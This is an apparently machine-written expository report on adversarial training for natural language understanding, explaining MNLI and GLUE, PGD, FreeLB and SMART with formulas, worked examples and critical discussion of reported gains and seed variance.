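# Targeted adversarial training for natural language understanding and its robustness gains

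## Language understanding tasks, adversarial examples and three meanings of robustness

Adversarial training makes a machine learning model harder to mislead. At each step, the training program looks for a small change to an input that worsens the model's answer, then adjusts the model so that it handles the altered input correctly too. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which can mislabel an image they had labeled correctly after a change too faint to see. When researchers applied the method to language models, the models also scored higher on ordinary tests with unaltered inputs, and for many researchers this became the main reason to use it.

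*Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (Pereira, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced targeted adversarial training (TAT), which belongs to this line of work. Most adversarial training pushes a model away from the correct answer towards any wrong one, whereas TAT pushes it towards a particular wrong answer that it often gives. Papers on such methods report gains in "robustness", a word that covers several quantities that do not necessarily improve together. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of the tasks, the training and the attacks.

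### The tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must predict how the hypothesis relates to the premise. An invented example of a premise is "The museum closed its east wing in March for repairs."

- "Part of the museum was shut in March" follows from it. The label is *entailment*.
- "The repairs took longer than planned" may or may not be true. The label is *neutral*.
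- "Every part of the museum stayed open throughout March" cannot be true if the premise is. The label is *contradiction*.

The largest dataset in this report is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed crowd workers a sentence from an existing text and asked for three new ones: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. This keeps the three labels about equally common. Four more workers labeled each pair in the development and test sets, and the majority label among the five became the gold label, the answer counted as correct. All five agreed on 58.2% of the pairs, and individual labels matched the gold label 88.7% of the time. A model with an accuracy in the high 80s therefore matches the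 gold label about as often as a single annotator does, and some of its remaining errors are on pairs where people disagree.

MNLI has 392,702 training pairs and draws its premises from ten genres, but only five of them (fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel guides) appear in the training data. The *matched* test set comes from those five genres, and the *mismatched* set from the other five, among them letters and face-to-face conversation. The change of genre had little effect on accuracy. The strongest baseline of Williams and colleagues scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched one. Moving to another dataset can lower accuracy far more. The same model scored only 60.7% on SNLI, an older inference dataset made from image captions, while a copy trained on SNLI scored 86.7%.

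MNLI is also one of the nine English tasks in GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled so that a single average score could represent general language understanding.

| Task | What the model decides | Possible answers | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2 | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 2 | 67,000 |
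| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 2 | 3,700 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 2 | 364,000 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | a score from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| MNLI | how a hypothesis stands to a premise | 3 | 393,000 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 2 | 105,000 |
| RTE | whether a premise entails a hypothesis | 2 | 2,500 |
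| WNLI | whether a sentence resolves a pronoun correctly | 2 | 634 |

Seven of the nine tasks are two-way choices with only one wrong answer, so a method that selects among wrong answers has only one option. The tasks also differ in size. MNLI has more than 150 times as many training examples as RTE, which is small enough for a large model to memorise easily. Techniques that discourage memorising therefore have more room to help on RTE.

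### From words to a loss

Most of the experiments on these tasks start from BERT, a language model introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) that set the pattern for several years of research. BERT splits a text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and represents each piece at the input as a vector of numbers, called an *embedding*. In the smaller version, BERT-base, twelve layers then transform these vectors. BERT also puts a special marker at the start of the text, and the marker's final vector serves as a summary of the whole text.

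Devlin and colleagues first trained the model on large amounts of unlabelled text. They then adapted it to each task (*fine-tuning*) by adding one layer that turns the summary vector into a probability for each label, and adjusting all 110 million parameters on the task's labelled examples. BERT-base reached 84.6% on matched MNLI and 83.4% on mismatched MNLI. Later researchers tried to improve on these scores.

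Fine-tuning needs a measure of how wrong an answer is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the gold label $y$. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36; at 0.1 it is 2.30. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters shows how a slight shift in each parameter would change the loss, and ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The same calculation also yields a gradient with respect to the *input*. This one shows how the loss would change if the parameters stayed put and each number in the embeddings shifted a little. An attacker who follows it upwards finds the changes that hurt the model most.

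### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, give a standard definition. For an input $x$ and a model $f$ with parameters $\theta$, an adversarial example is an input

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x;\theta) \ne f(x';\theta).$$

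Here $\delta$ is the *perturbation*, the change made to the input, and $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation bound*, the largest size allowed for that change in a chosen norm. The formula leaves unstated the condition that $x'$ must have the same right answer as $x$. If the right answer has changed, a model that changes its prediction has made no mistake. A small $\epsilon$ more or less guarantees this condition for images but not for text, which causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

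*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effects of tiny input changes to the many additions that a network performs. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ input numbers, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of about 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the shift is about 10, although no single pixel has changed visibly. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one such step along the sign of the input gradient. It raised the error of a network for handwritten digits to 89.4%. Training with a loss weighted equally between clean digits and freshly perturbed ones reduced the error under the same attack to 17.9%.

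Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the procedure in the form that almost all later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, an attacker finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most while the model is held fixed. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible, on average, over the training data.

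Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which here climbs the loss. It starts from a random perturbation within the bound and repeats two operations. It takes a step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of the input gradient, and if the result lies outside the bound, it moves it back to the nearest permitted point (the projection, written $\Pi$):

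$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big).$$

In an invented case with two input numbers, neither number may change by more than $\epsilon = 0.10$, the step size is 0.06, and the random start is $\delta = (0.02, -0.03)$. The loss rises if the first number grows and the second shrinks, so one step gives $(0.08, -0.09)$, which is within the bound. Another step in the same direction gives $(0.14, -0.15)$, which the projection cuts back to $(0.10, -0.10)$. If the gradient for the second number has changed sign at this point, the next step gives $(0.16, -0.04)$, which the projection cuts back to $(0.10, -0.04)$. After a fixed number of rounds, the trainer adds the last $\delta$ to the input, computes the loss there and updates the parameters. The search starts over the next time the same training example comes up, because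 the model has changed.

A search of $K$ steps needs $K$ extra forward and backward passes through the network for every parameter update. Shorter searches need less computation but can leave the network vulnerable to stronger attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained image networks on the one-step attack with a large $\epsilon$, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that attack produces. They resisted the one-step attack but showed no resistance to PGD, a more thorough version of it.

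### Why text is harder

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a small amount, because there is no continuous path between words for a gradient to follow. The attacker can instead replace words with near-synonyms until the model makes an error, which is called a word substitution attack, but there are many combinations to search. Altinisik and colleagues count $(n+1)^m$ versions of a sentence with $m$ words and $n$ candidate replacements for each word. For twenty words with ten candidates each, that is about $7 \times 10^{20}$ versions.

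The worse problem is the definition's unstated condition that the edit must not change the correct label. GLUE comes with a set of diagnostic pairs in which a small edit changes the relation between two sentences. In one pair, the timing of a meeting "has not been set" in one sentence and "has not been considered" in the other. Suppose instead that the hypothesis repeats the premise and both contain "has not been set", so the label is entailment. If an attacker replaces "set" with "considered" in the hypothesis, the correct label becomes neutral, since people may have considered a time without setting one. A model should change its answer here, and training it to keep the original answer would teach it an error. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) doubt that anyone can reliably change words while preserving the label without human checks.

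Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the problem by perturbing word embeddings rather than the words themselves. Embeddings are continuous, so the gradient methods from image work apply directly. A model can make a perturbation of fixed size harmless by learning very large embeddings, so they normalised the embeddings first. They tried both ordinary adversarial training, which looks for the perturbation that most lowers the probability of the gold label, and *virtual adversarial training* (VAT), which looks for the one that most changes the model's own prediction and penalises that change. VAT doesn't need gold labels, so it can also use unlabelled text.

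On IMDB film reviews, the error rate of their model fell from 7.39% to 6.21% with adversarial training and to 5.91% with VAT. As a control, they replaced the adversarial perturbations with random ones of comparable size. This reduced the error only to 7.20% when applied to labelled reviews, and to 6.78% when applied to both labelled and unlabelled reviews. So most of the gain came from the direction of the perturbations, and the rest from noise. Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings, moving "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the nineteenth. The two words were presumably close in the baseline model because they occur in the same grammatical positions. But on a dataset of short review snippets with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples, VAT alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%.

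Miyato and colleagues stated explicitly that they no longer intended the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker who can only type text has no access to the embeddings. They presented it purely as a *regulariser*, to reduce overfitting. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, considered an adversary in the embedding space strictly stronger than one limited to text, since it can make changes that no wording could produce. This seems right only if the bound on the perturbation, $\epsilon$, is large enough to include the embeddings of the substitute words. If $\epsilon$ is small, every real substitution may lie outside the region on which the model trained.

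### A cost in images, a gain in text

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered data. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 95.2% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues put the losses in the literature at up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on the larger ImageNet. There are exceptions. An early one was the digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Still, the contrast with text was marked enough that several groups looked for a cause.

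Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, suggest that the discreteness of text is an advantage in adversarial training, because an adversarial text can be an ordinary typo that may appear again in the model's input, whereas an adversarial image contains a pattern that no camera would record. To test the idea, they converted images into sequences of "visual words" from a learned codebook and trained on adversarial versions of these sequences. A standard image network's accuracy stayed about the same on clean ImageNet pictures (76.1% before, 76.5% after) and rose from 12.2% to 30.7% under the fast gradient sign attack. This result supports their explanation for images. The explanation fits the gains in text less well, because Miyato and colleagues obtained theirs with perturbed embeddings that don't correspond to any text.

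*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) instead speculates that perturbations of embeddings may happen to stay close to the region that real data occupy, and that pre-training on unlabelled text may also help to reconcile accuracy with resistance. It leaves the analysis to future work.

Part of the contrast may come from how $\epsilon$ was chosen. In the image experiments, Mądry and colleagues set it to describe what an attacker is allowed to do. Miyato and colleagues chose it by looking for the best accuracy on held-out data. Their method will tend to raise clean accuracy, whereas a bound meant to cover an attacker's options may well be too large to do so. It is hard to tell how much of the difference this explains without experiments that set $\epsilon$ by the same rule in both fields.

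### Three quantities under one name

*Clean accuracy* is the share of correct answers on unaltered test data of the same kind as the training data. The matched MNLI test measures it.

*Transfer accuracy* is the share of correct answers a model gives on a dataset, domain or language it was not trained on. Mismatched MNLI is an easier test of this, and the caption dataset is a harder one.

*Accuracy under attack* is the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly after an attacker alters them. Many papers instead report the *attack success rate*, the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

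Some invented numbers show how far these can diverge. Imagine three versions of one model, each with 1,000 test inputs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 55.0% | 21.0% | 75.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 86.0% | 62.0% | 21.0% | 75.6% |
| Substituted words | 83.5% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 46.1% |

Training on perturbed embeddings raises clean accuracy by two points and transfer accuracy by seven, so a researcher could fairly call the model more robust to new data. Accuracy under attack doesn't change, with the model still answering 210 inputs correctly. The attack success rate rises slightly, because the attacker now overturns 650 of 860 correct answers, compared with 630 of 840 before. Training on substituted words more than doubles accuracy under attack, but it lowers clean accuracy by half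 a point and leaves transfer accuracy unchanged.

The pattern is plausible. Altinisik and colleagues compared the two approaches on sentiment classification and found that perturbing embeddings improved accuracy on unseen data more, while altering the text improved resistance to attacks more. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, measured all three quantities for several ways of changing the training data. More data improved both transfer accuracy and resistance to attack. Earlier work had found that filtering the data improved transfer in language inference, but in this study it lowered transfer accuracy in question answering and image classification.

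Accuracy under attack also depends on the attack, so the attack should be named with the score. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD. It scored about 86% against perturbations computed on a separate, ordinarily trained copy of the network. A model looks more robust when the attack is weak or was used in its training. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) criticizes earlier work that trained on altered text because most of those studies tested their models only against the attack used in training.

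Pereira and colleagues tested TAT on GLUE, on inference datasets that the model had not trained on, and on inference in other languages. They measured clean and transfer accuracy but did not test the model under attack.

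## FreeLB: adversarial steps on word embeddings

TAT grew out of two earlier methods, FreeLB and SMART, which both perturb embeddings during fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built FreeLB (short for "free large-batch"), the first of the two, on the PGD search. FreeLB trains on every perturbation the search produces, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses only the last one.

### Where the free gradients come from

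Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with a K-step search takes roughly K+1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Much of this computation is wasted. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the input can also compute the gradients for the parameters with almost no extra work, but ordinary PGD training doesn't use the parameter gradients until the search is over.

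The "free" training method of Shafahi and colleagues runs one pass on a batch of images, then simultaneously updates the parameters to reduce the loss and the perturbation to increase it. It repeats this $m$ times on each batch and divides the number of epochs by $m$ to compensate. On CIFAR-10 with $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes, against 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for training with seven-step PGD. The network classified 46.8% of images correctly under a twenty-step PGD attack, about the same as the PGD-trained network (45.8%), and was slightly less accurate on clean images (86.0% against 87.3%).

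This scheme updates the parameters after every step, so each perturbation is computed for a network that has since changed. Zhu and colleagues saw this as a weakness, and FreeLB therefore keeps the parameters fixed until the search for a perturbation has finished.

### The algorithm

Let $X$ be the matrix of embeddings for one input, with a row for each word piece. For every batch, the program does the following:

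1. It draws a random perturbation $\delta_0$, with each entry between $-\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$ and $\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of entries.
2. It runs $X + \delta$ through the network and computes the gradients of the loss for both the parameters and the perturbation.
3. It adds $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. It moves the perturbation uphill by a distance $\alpha$ and, if the result lies outside the bound, projects it back.
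5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, it updates the parameters once, using the total.

The uphill move differs slightly from the sign-based version used for images:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F \le \epsilon}\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\lVert\nabla_\delta L\rVert_F}\right).$$

The subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The bound applies to the whole input, so a large change to one word can count as much toward it as slight changes to every word.

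Averaging the gradients in this way approximately solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} L\big(f(X+\delta_t;\theta),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{I}_t$ contains the perturbations that lie within $\alpha t$ of the random start and also within the bound $\epsilon$. The average over K perturbed copies of each input works like a batch K times as large, hence the name.

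At $t = 0$ the set contains only the random start, so the first of the K terms is the loss under random noise. In the algorithm as printed, the last uphill step has no effect because the parameters are updated without another pass. Zhu and colleagues set K to 2 on MNLI, so half of each parameter update comes from random noise and the other half from a point one step away from it. In Miyato and colleagues' film-review experiments, random noise alone produced a small part of the gain. Zhu and colleagues ran no such control, so it is hard to say how much of FreeLB's improvement on MNLI depends on the adversarial direction.

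| Method | Passes per batch | Parameter updates per batch | Perturbations trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | none |
| K-step PGD | K + 1 | 1 | the last |
| Free training | m | m | all m |
| FreeLB | K | 1 | all K |

With K at 2 or 3, the values used on GLUE, FreeLB saves one of the three or four passes that PGD needs. It still takes two or three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and "free" refers only to the parameter gradients. The overhead still discourages people from using it. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on formal reasoning, describes a small model that scored 57.53 both with FreeLB and with a consistency penalty that takes less compute. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

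### One dropout mask for the whole search

Fine-tuning usually includes *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass so that the model doesn't come to rely on any of them. This selection is called the dropout mask. If every pass uses a new mask, each uphill step uses a gradient from one thinned-out network, and the next pass applies the resulting perturbation to a different one. Dropout then causes the same mismatch that Zhu and colleagues criticised in free training. They avoid this by drawing one mask per batch and reusing it for all K passes.

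Zhu and colleagues tested mask reuse on three small GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT with more pre-training. On RTE, ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.6%, FreeLB with fresh masks 87.1%, and FreeLB with a reused mask 88.1%. On CoLA the scores were 67.6, 69.3 and 71.1, and on MRPC 90.7, 90.9 and 91.4. Reuse accounts for between two fifths and two thirds of the gain, a large share for what looks like an implementation detail. With fresh masks, FreeLB did no better than PGD on any of the three tasks. Zhu and colleagues state that they reused masks in all their RoBERTa experiments, which presumably includes the PGD runs. If PGD was run with fresh masks, reuse could explain all of FreeLB's advantage over PGD on these tasks.

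### Scores on GLUE

FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4. The largest gain was on RTE, from 66.4% to 70.1%, and matched MNLI rose from 84.6% to 85.7%, but MRPC accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.5%. For RoBERTa-large, an ensemble of seven models per task raised the overall score from 88.5 to 88.8.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the methods on GLUE's development data, which researchers can score themselves. The table gives RoBERTa-large's median score over five runs with different random seeds, and the spread across runs in brackets. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100.

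| Task | Ordinary | PGD | Free training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.53 (0.2) | 90.02 (0.2) | 90.61 (0.1) |
| RTE | 85.61 (1.7) | 87.41 (0.9) | 86.69 (15) | 88.13 (1.2) |
| CoLA | 67.57 (1.3) | 69.67 (1.2) | 68.80 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) |
| MRPC | 90.69 (0.5) | 90.93 (0.2) | 90.69 (0.4) | 91.42 (0.7) |
| SST-2 | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.44 (0.1) | 96.10 (0.2) | 96.79 (0.2) |

Zhu and colleagues used the MNLI baseline of 90.2 published by RoBERTa's developers and did not rerun it, so some of the 0.4-point gain may come from differences in set-up. PGD also achieved most of that gain. The spread of 15 for free training on RTE comes from a single run that failed to learn.

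### How large a gain has to be

In fine-tuning, the random seed determines the starting values of the new final layer and the order of the training examples. On a small task, changing the seed can move the score by more than many published improvements. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE 625 times, changing only the seeds. The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points, partly because some runs failed to learn. The best run scored 77.3%, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model. A researcher who reported only the best seed could therefore have claimed a gain nearly three times the size of FreeLB's on RTE with no change in method. On the much larger SST-2, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points.

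*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows the same contrast. The variance over five seeds is 18.22 on what appears to be a version of RTE and 0.07 on QQP, which correspond to standard deviations of about 4.3 and 0.3 points.

The runs of Zhu and colleagues varied less, but still by more than a point on RTE. They describe the bracketed figures as variances in one table and standard deviations in another, which makes little difference for values near 1. If the figures are standard deviations, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and medians are a little noisier, so a gain of less than two points on RTE could easily be luck. FreeLB's gain of 2.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning is slightly above that threshold, but its lead of 0.7 points over PGD is below it. The RTE development set has only 277 examples,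 so the first difference amounts to seven examples and the second to two.

The consistency of the results is better evidence. FreeLB had the highest median of the compared methods on all eight GLUE tasks in the development comparison, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. However, Zhu and colleagues chose the best $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ and K for each task and gave PGD the same $\alpha$ and K. If they chose these values based on FreeLB's results, PGD was at a disadvantage.

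Gains on development data can also shrink on a test set. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, FreeLB scored 78.8% on development data, compared with a published 78.4% for RoBERTa. On the test set, FreeLB scored 72.2% and RoBERTa scored 72.1%.

### The loss around an example

All of these scores are clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether FreeLB had made the model steadier around each input, by measuring the largest rise in loss that a permitted perturbation can cause:

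$$\Delta L_{\max}(X,\epsilon) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f(X+\delta;\theta),y\big) - L\big(f(X;\theta),y\big).$$

They estimated it with 2,000 steps of PGD, far more than they used in training, on development examples that all the compared models classified correctly. For each example they chose a radius $\epsilon$ within which one reference model always gave the right answer. This favours the reference model, so they did the comparison twice, once with the FreeLB model as the reference and once with the PGD model.

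On the 227 RTE examples, with FreeLB as the reference, the median rise was $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ after ordinary fine-tuning, $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$ after PGD training and $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ after FreeLB. FreeLB still had the smallest median with PGD as the reference, and the same was true on MRPC and CoLA.

The ranking is consistent, but the quantities are tiny. A model with a clean loss of $4.5 \times 10^{-4}$ gives the correct label a probability of 99.95%, and a rise of $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ lowers this to 99.90%. The median example was not close to being misclassified under any of the training methods. The examples an attacker could flip lie in the tail of the distribution, where the results depend on the reference model. On RTE, the standard deviation of the rise for the FreeLB model was 0.16 when FreeLB was the reference and 1.1 when PGD was. Some of this dependence follows from the design,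 because a model that stays correct throughout the ball on a two-way task can't have a loss above 0.69. The experiment therefore supports a claim about smoothness near typical inputs, but it provides little evidence about accuracy under attack, and Zhu and colleagues ran no attack that changes words.

### Embedding adversaries and text adversaries

Their claim that an embedding adversary is strictly stronger than a text adversary therefore depends on whether the permitted perturbation ball contains the embeddings of the substitute words.

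Replacing a word with embedding $v$ by one with embedding $v'$ is the same as adding a perturbation that equals $v' - v$ in one row and zero in all the others. Its norm is the distance between the two embeddings. If an attacker replaces several words, the squared distances add up, and the combined change lies within the ball only if

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lVert v'_i - v_i\rVert^2} \le \epsilon.$$

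Suppose every synonym is 0.4 away from the word it replaces. Zhu and colleagues' bound of 0.6 on SST-2 would then allow two substitutions (a combined distance of 0.57) but not three (0.69). Their bound of 0.15 on RTE would allow none.

Measured distances are harder to find, but *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives them for BERT-tiny, a miniature BERT with 30,522 word pieces. The distance from a word piece to its nearest neighbour, measured as the largest change in any one number of the embedding, has a median of 0.106 and a minimum of 0.030. Each embedding has 128 numbers, so the median corresponds to somewhere between 0.106 and 1.2 in FreeLB's norm. The bounds on most GLUE tasks, from 0.15 to 0.6, fall within this range, so the claim remains uncertain even for BERT-tiny, and RoBERTa-large may well differ. The figures do make the claim very doubtful for WNLI, where Zhu and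 colleagues used a bound of 0.01. Using the nearest neighbour also favours the claim, since a synonym may be much further away.

Even if the ball contains the substitute, training may not reach it. On RTE, the perturbations that FreeLB trains on lie at most 0.06 from the random start, which spreads its change over every word in the input, while a substitution changes only one word. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) similarly argues that a ball often fails to capture the geometry of substitutions. Some edits also lie outside any ball, because inserting a distracting sentence, for example, changes the number of rows in $X$, which adding $\delta$ cannot do.

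A weaker version of the claim may still hold. In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest embedding perturbation that shifts a model's output as much as a given word substitution does. They could match the two and predict the size of the matching perturbation from the text. A perturbation can thus do as much damage as a substitution without coming near the substitute's embedding, and training against perturbations might give some protection against substitutions. But the two may exploit different weaknesses, so a model could learn to resist one and remain vulnerable to the other.

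The obvious fix is to enlarge the ball that limits the perturbation. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that this helped considerably against one word substitution attack but not against another. A larger ball also brings back the problem that led researchers to perturb embeddings instead of words. *SemRoDe* (2024) reports that after enough steps without the usual bound, a perturbed embedding ends up closer to a different word, which may not be a synonym. If it isn't, the model may be trained on the old label for a sentence whose meaning has changed.

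## SMART: penalising changes of prediction near each example

FreeLB trains a model to predict the gold label at perturbed embeddings. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the ordinary loss on clean inputs and adds two terms. One penalises any change in the model's prediction near a training example, and the other limits each parameter update. Both are meant to reduce overfitting, since a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can fit a few thousand examples in many ways, including some that make its predictions change sharply between neighbouring inputs.

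### A penalty that ignores the gold label

SMART's training objective, without the second term, is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} D_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i+\delta;\theta)\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ gives the probabilities of all the labels and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The norm here is the largest change in any single number of the embeddings. $D_s$ measures how far apart two predictions are, and it builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of label probabilities $P$ and $Q$,

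$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

This is zero when the two sets agree, and it grows when $Q$ gives little probability to labels that are likely under $P$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the value, so Jiang and colleagues add the two directions together:

$$D_s(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

Suppose a model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a clean input, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after a perturbation. Then

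$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.7\log\tfrac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}=0.085,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.7}+0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.2}+0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}=0.092,$$

and $D_s$ is 0.177. The model still predicts entailment, so the perturbation hasn't cost it a correct answer, but the penalty is already positive.

This calculation does not use the gold label. If the label is entailment, the perturbation raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.36 to 0.69. If it is neutral, the perturbation lowers the loss from 1.61 to 1.20, and FreeLB would search in the opposite direction. The penalty is 0.177 in both cases. Virtual adversarial training (VAT), which Miyato and colleagues had applied to film reviews, uses the same idea. Jiang and colleagues credit earlier uses of the penalty in semi-supervised learning and image classification, and describe theirs as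 the first in fine-tuning a pre-trained language model. For STS-B, where the model predicts a score, they replace $D_s$ with the squared difference between the two scores.

The penalty depends only on how much the model's predictions change near each example, not on whether they are correct. A model that gave every input the same probabilities would incur no penalty, so SMART still needs the ordinary loss for the model to learn the task. Ignoring the gold label may be an advantage where that label is doubtful. Jiang and colleagues grouped MNLI development examples by how far the five annotators agreed, and SMART's gain over ordinary fine-tuning was larger on examples where the annotators disagreed more.

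### Why the search starts from noise

To find the worst perturbation, the program follows the gradient of $D_s$ uphill, but that gradient is zero at the clean input. $D_s$ can't be negative, and it equals zero at $\delta=0$, where the two predictions are the same, so the clean input is a minimum. Cross-entropy usually has a nonzero gradient there, since a small change to the input can make the gold label either more or less likely.

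The two-label case shows what a random start achieves. Let $p$ be the probability of the first label and $g$ the gradient of its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with respect to the embeddings. For small perturbations,

$$D_s\approx p(1-p)\,(g\cdot\delta)^2,\qquad \nabla_\delta D_s\approx 2p(1-p)\,(g\cdot\delta)\,g.$$

The gradient is zero at $\delta=0$, but at almost any other point it is parallel to $g$, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. One step from a random start is therefore enough to find either $g$ or its opposite, and the squared change in prediction is the same for both. With three labels, the prediction can change in two independent ways, and a single step only partly aligns with the more sensitive direction.

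Jiang and colleagues draw the starting perturbation from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ and take one step. They scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, multiply it by $10^{-3}$ and project the result back into the bound of $10^{-5}$. The step is a hundred times larger than the bound, so the projection cuts every sizeable entry back to $\pm 10^{-5}$, which makes the result close to a step along the sign of the gradient, as in the image attacks.

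This bound is about a ten-thousandth of the median distance between neighbouring word pieces in BERT-tiny. In RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, the largest permitted perturbation of a sentence of thirty word pieces has a length of about 0.0018 in FreeLB's norm. That is roughly 1% of the 0.15 that Zhu and colleagues allowed on RTE. Any protection SMART gives against word substitutions therefore can't come from training at the substitutes' embeddings.

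### Holding back each update

The second term compares the model with its own earlier self. In its basic form, the new parameters solve

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\; F(\theta)+\mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta_t)\big),$$

where $F$ is the objective above and $\mu$ is a weight, set to 1. This is a *Bregman proximal* term, after a family of distance-like measures that includes the KL divergence. Both predictions are for the clean input, one from the new parameters and one from the old. An update can therefore change many parameters at no cost if it leaves the predictions alone. Jiang and colleagues wanted the term to preserve what the model had learned in pre-training, which aggressive fine-tuning can destroy.

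The basic form runs into the same zero slope as the search. Each update starts from the old parameters, where the two predictions agree, so the term has no gradient. It could only begin to act after a first step, and Jiang and colleagues take a single step per update. The version they actually use avoids this by comparing the model with a running average of its past parameters:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=\beta\,\tilde\theta_t+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t,$$

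with $\beta$ at 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 afterwards. In practice the term pulls the model's predictions back towards those of this slower-moving average.

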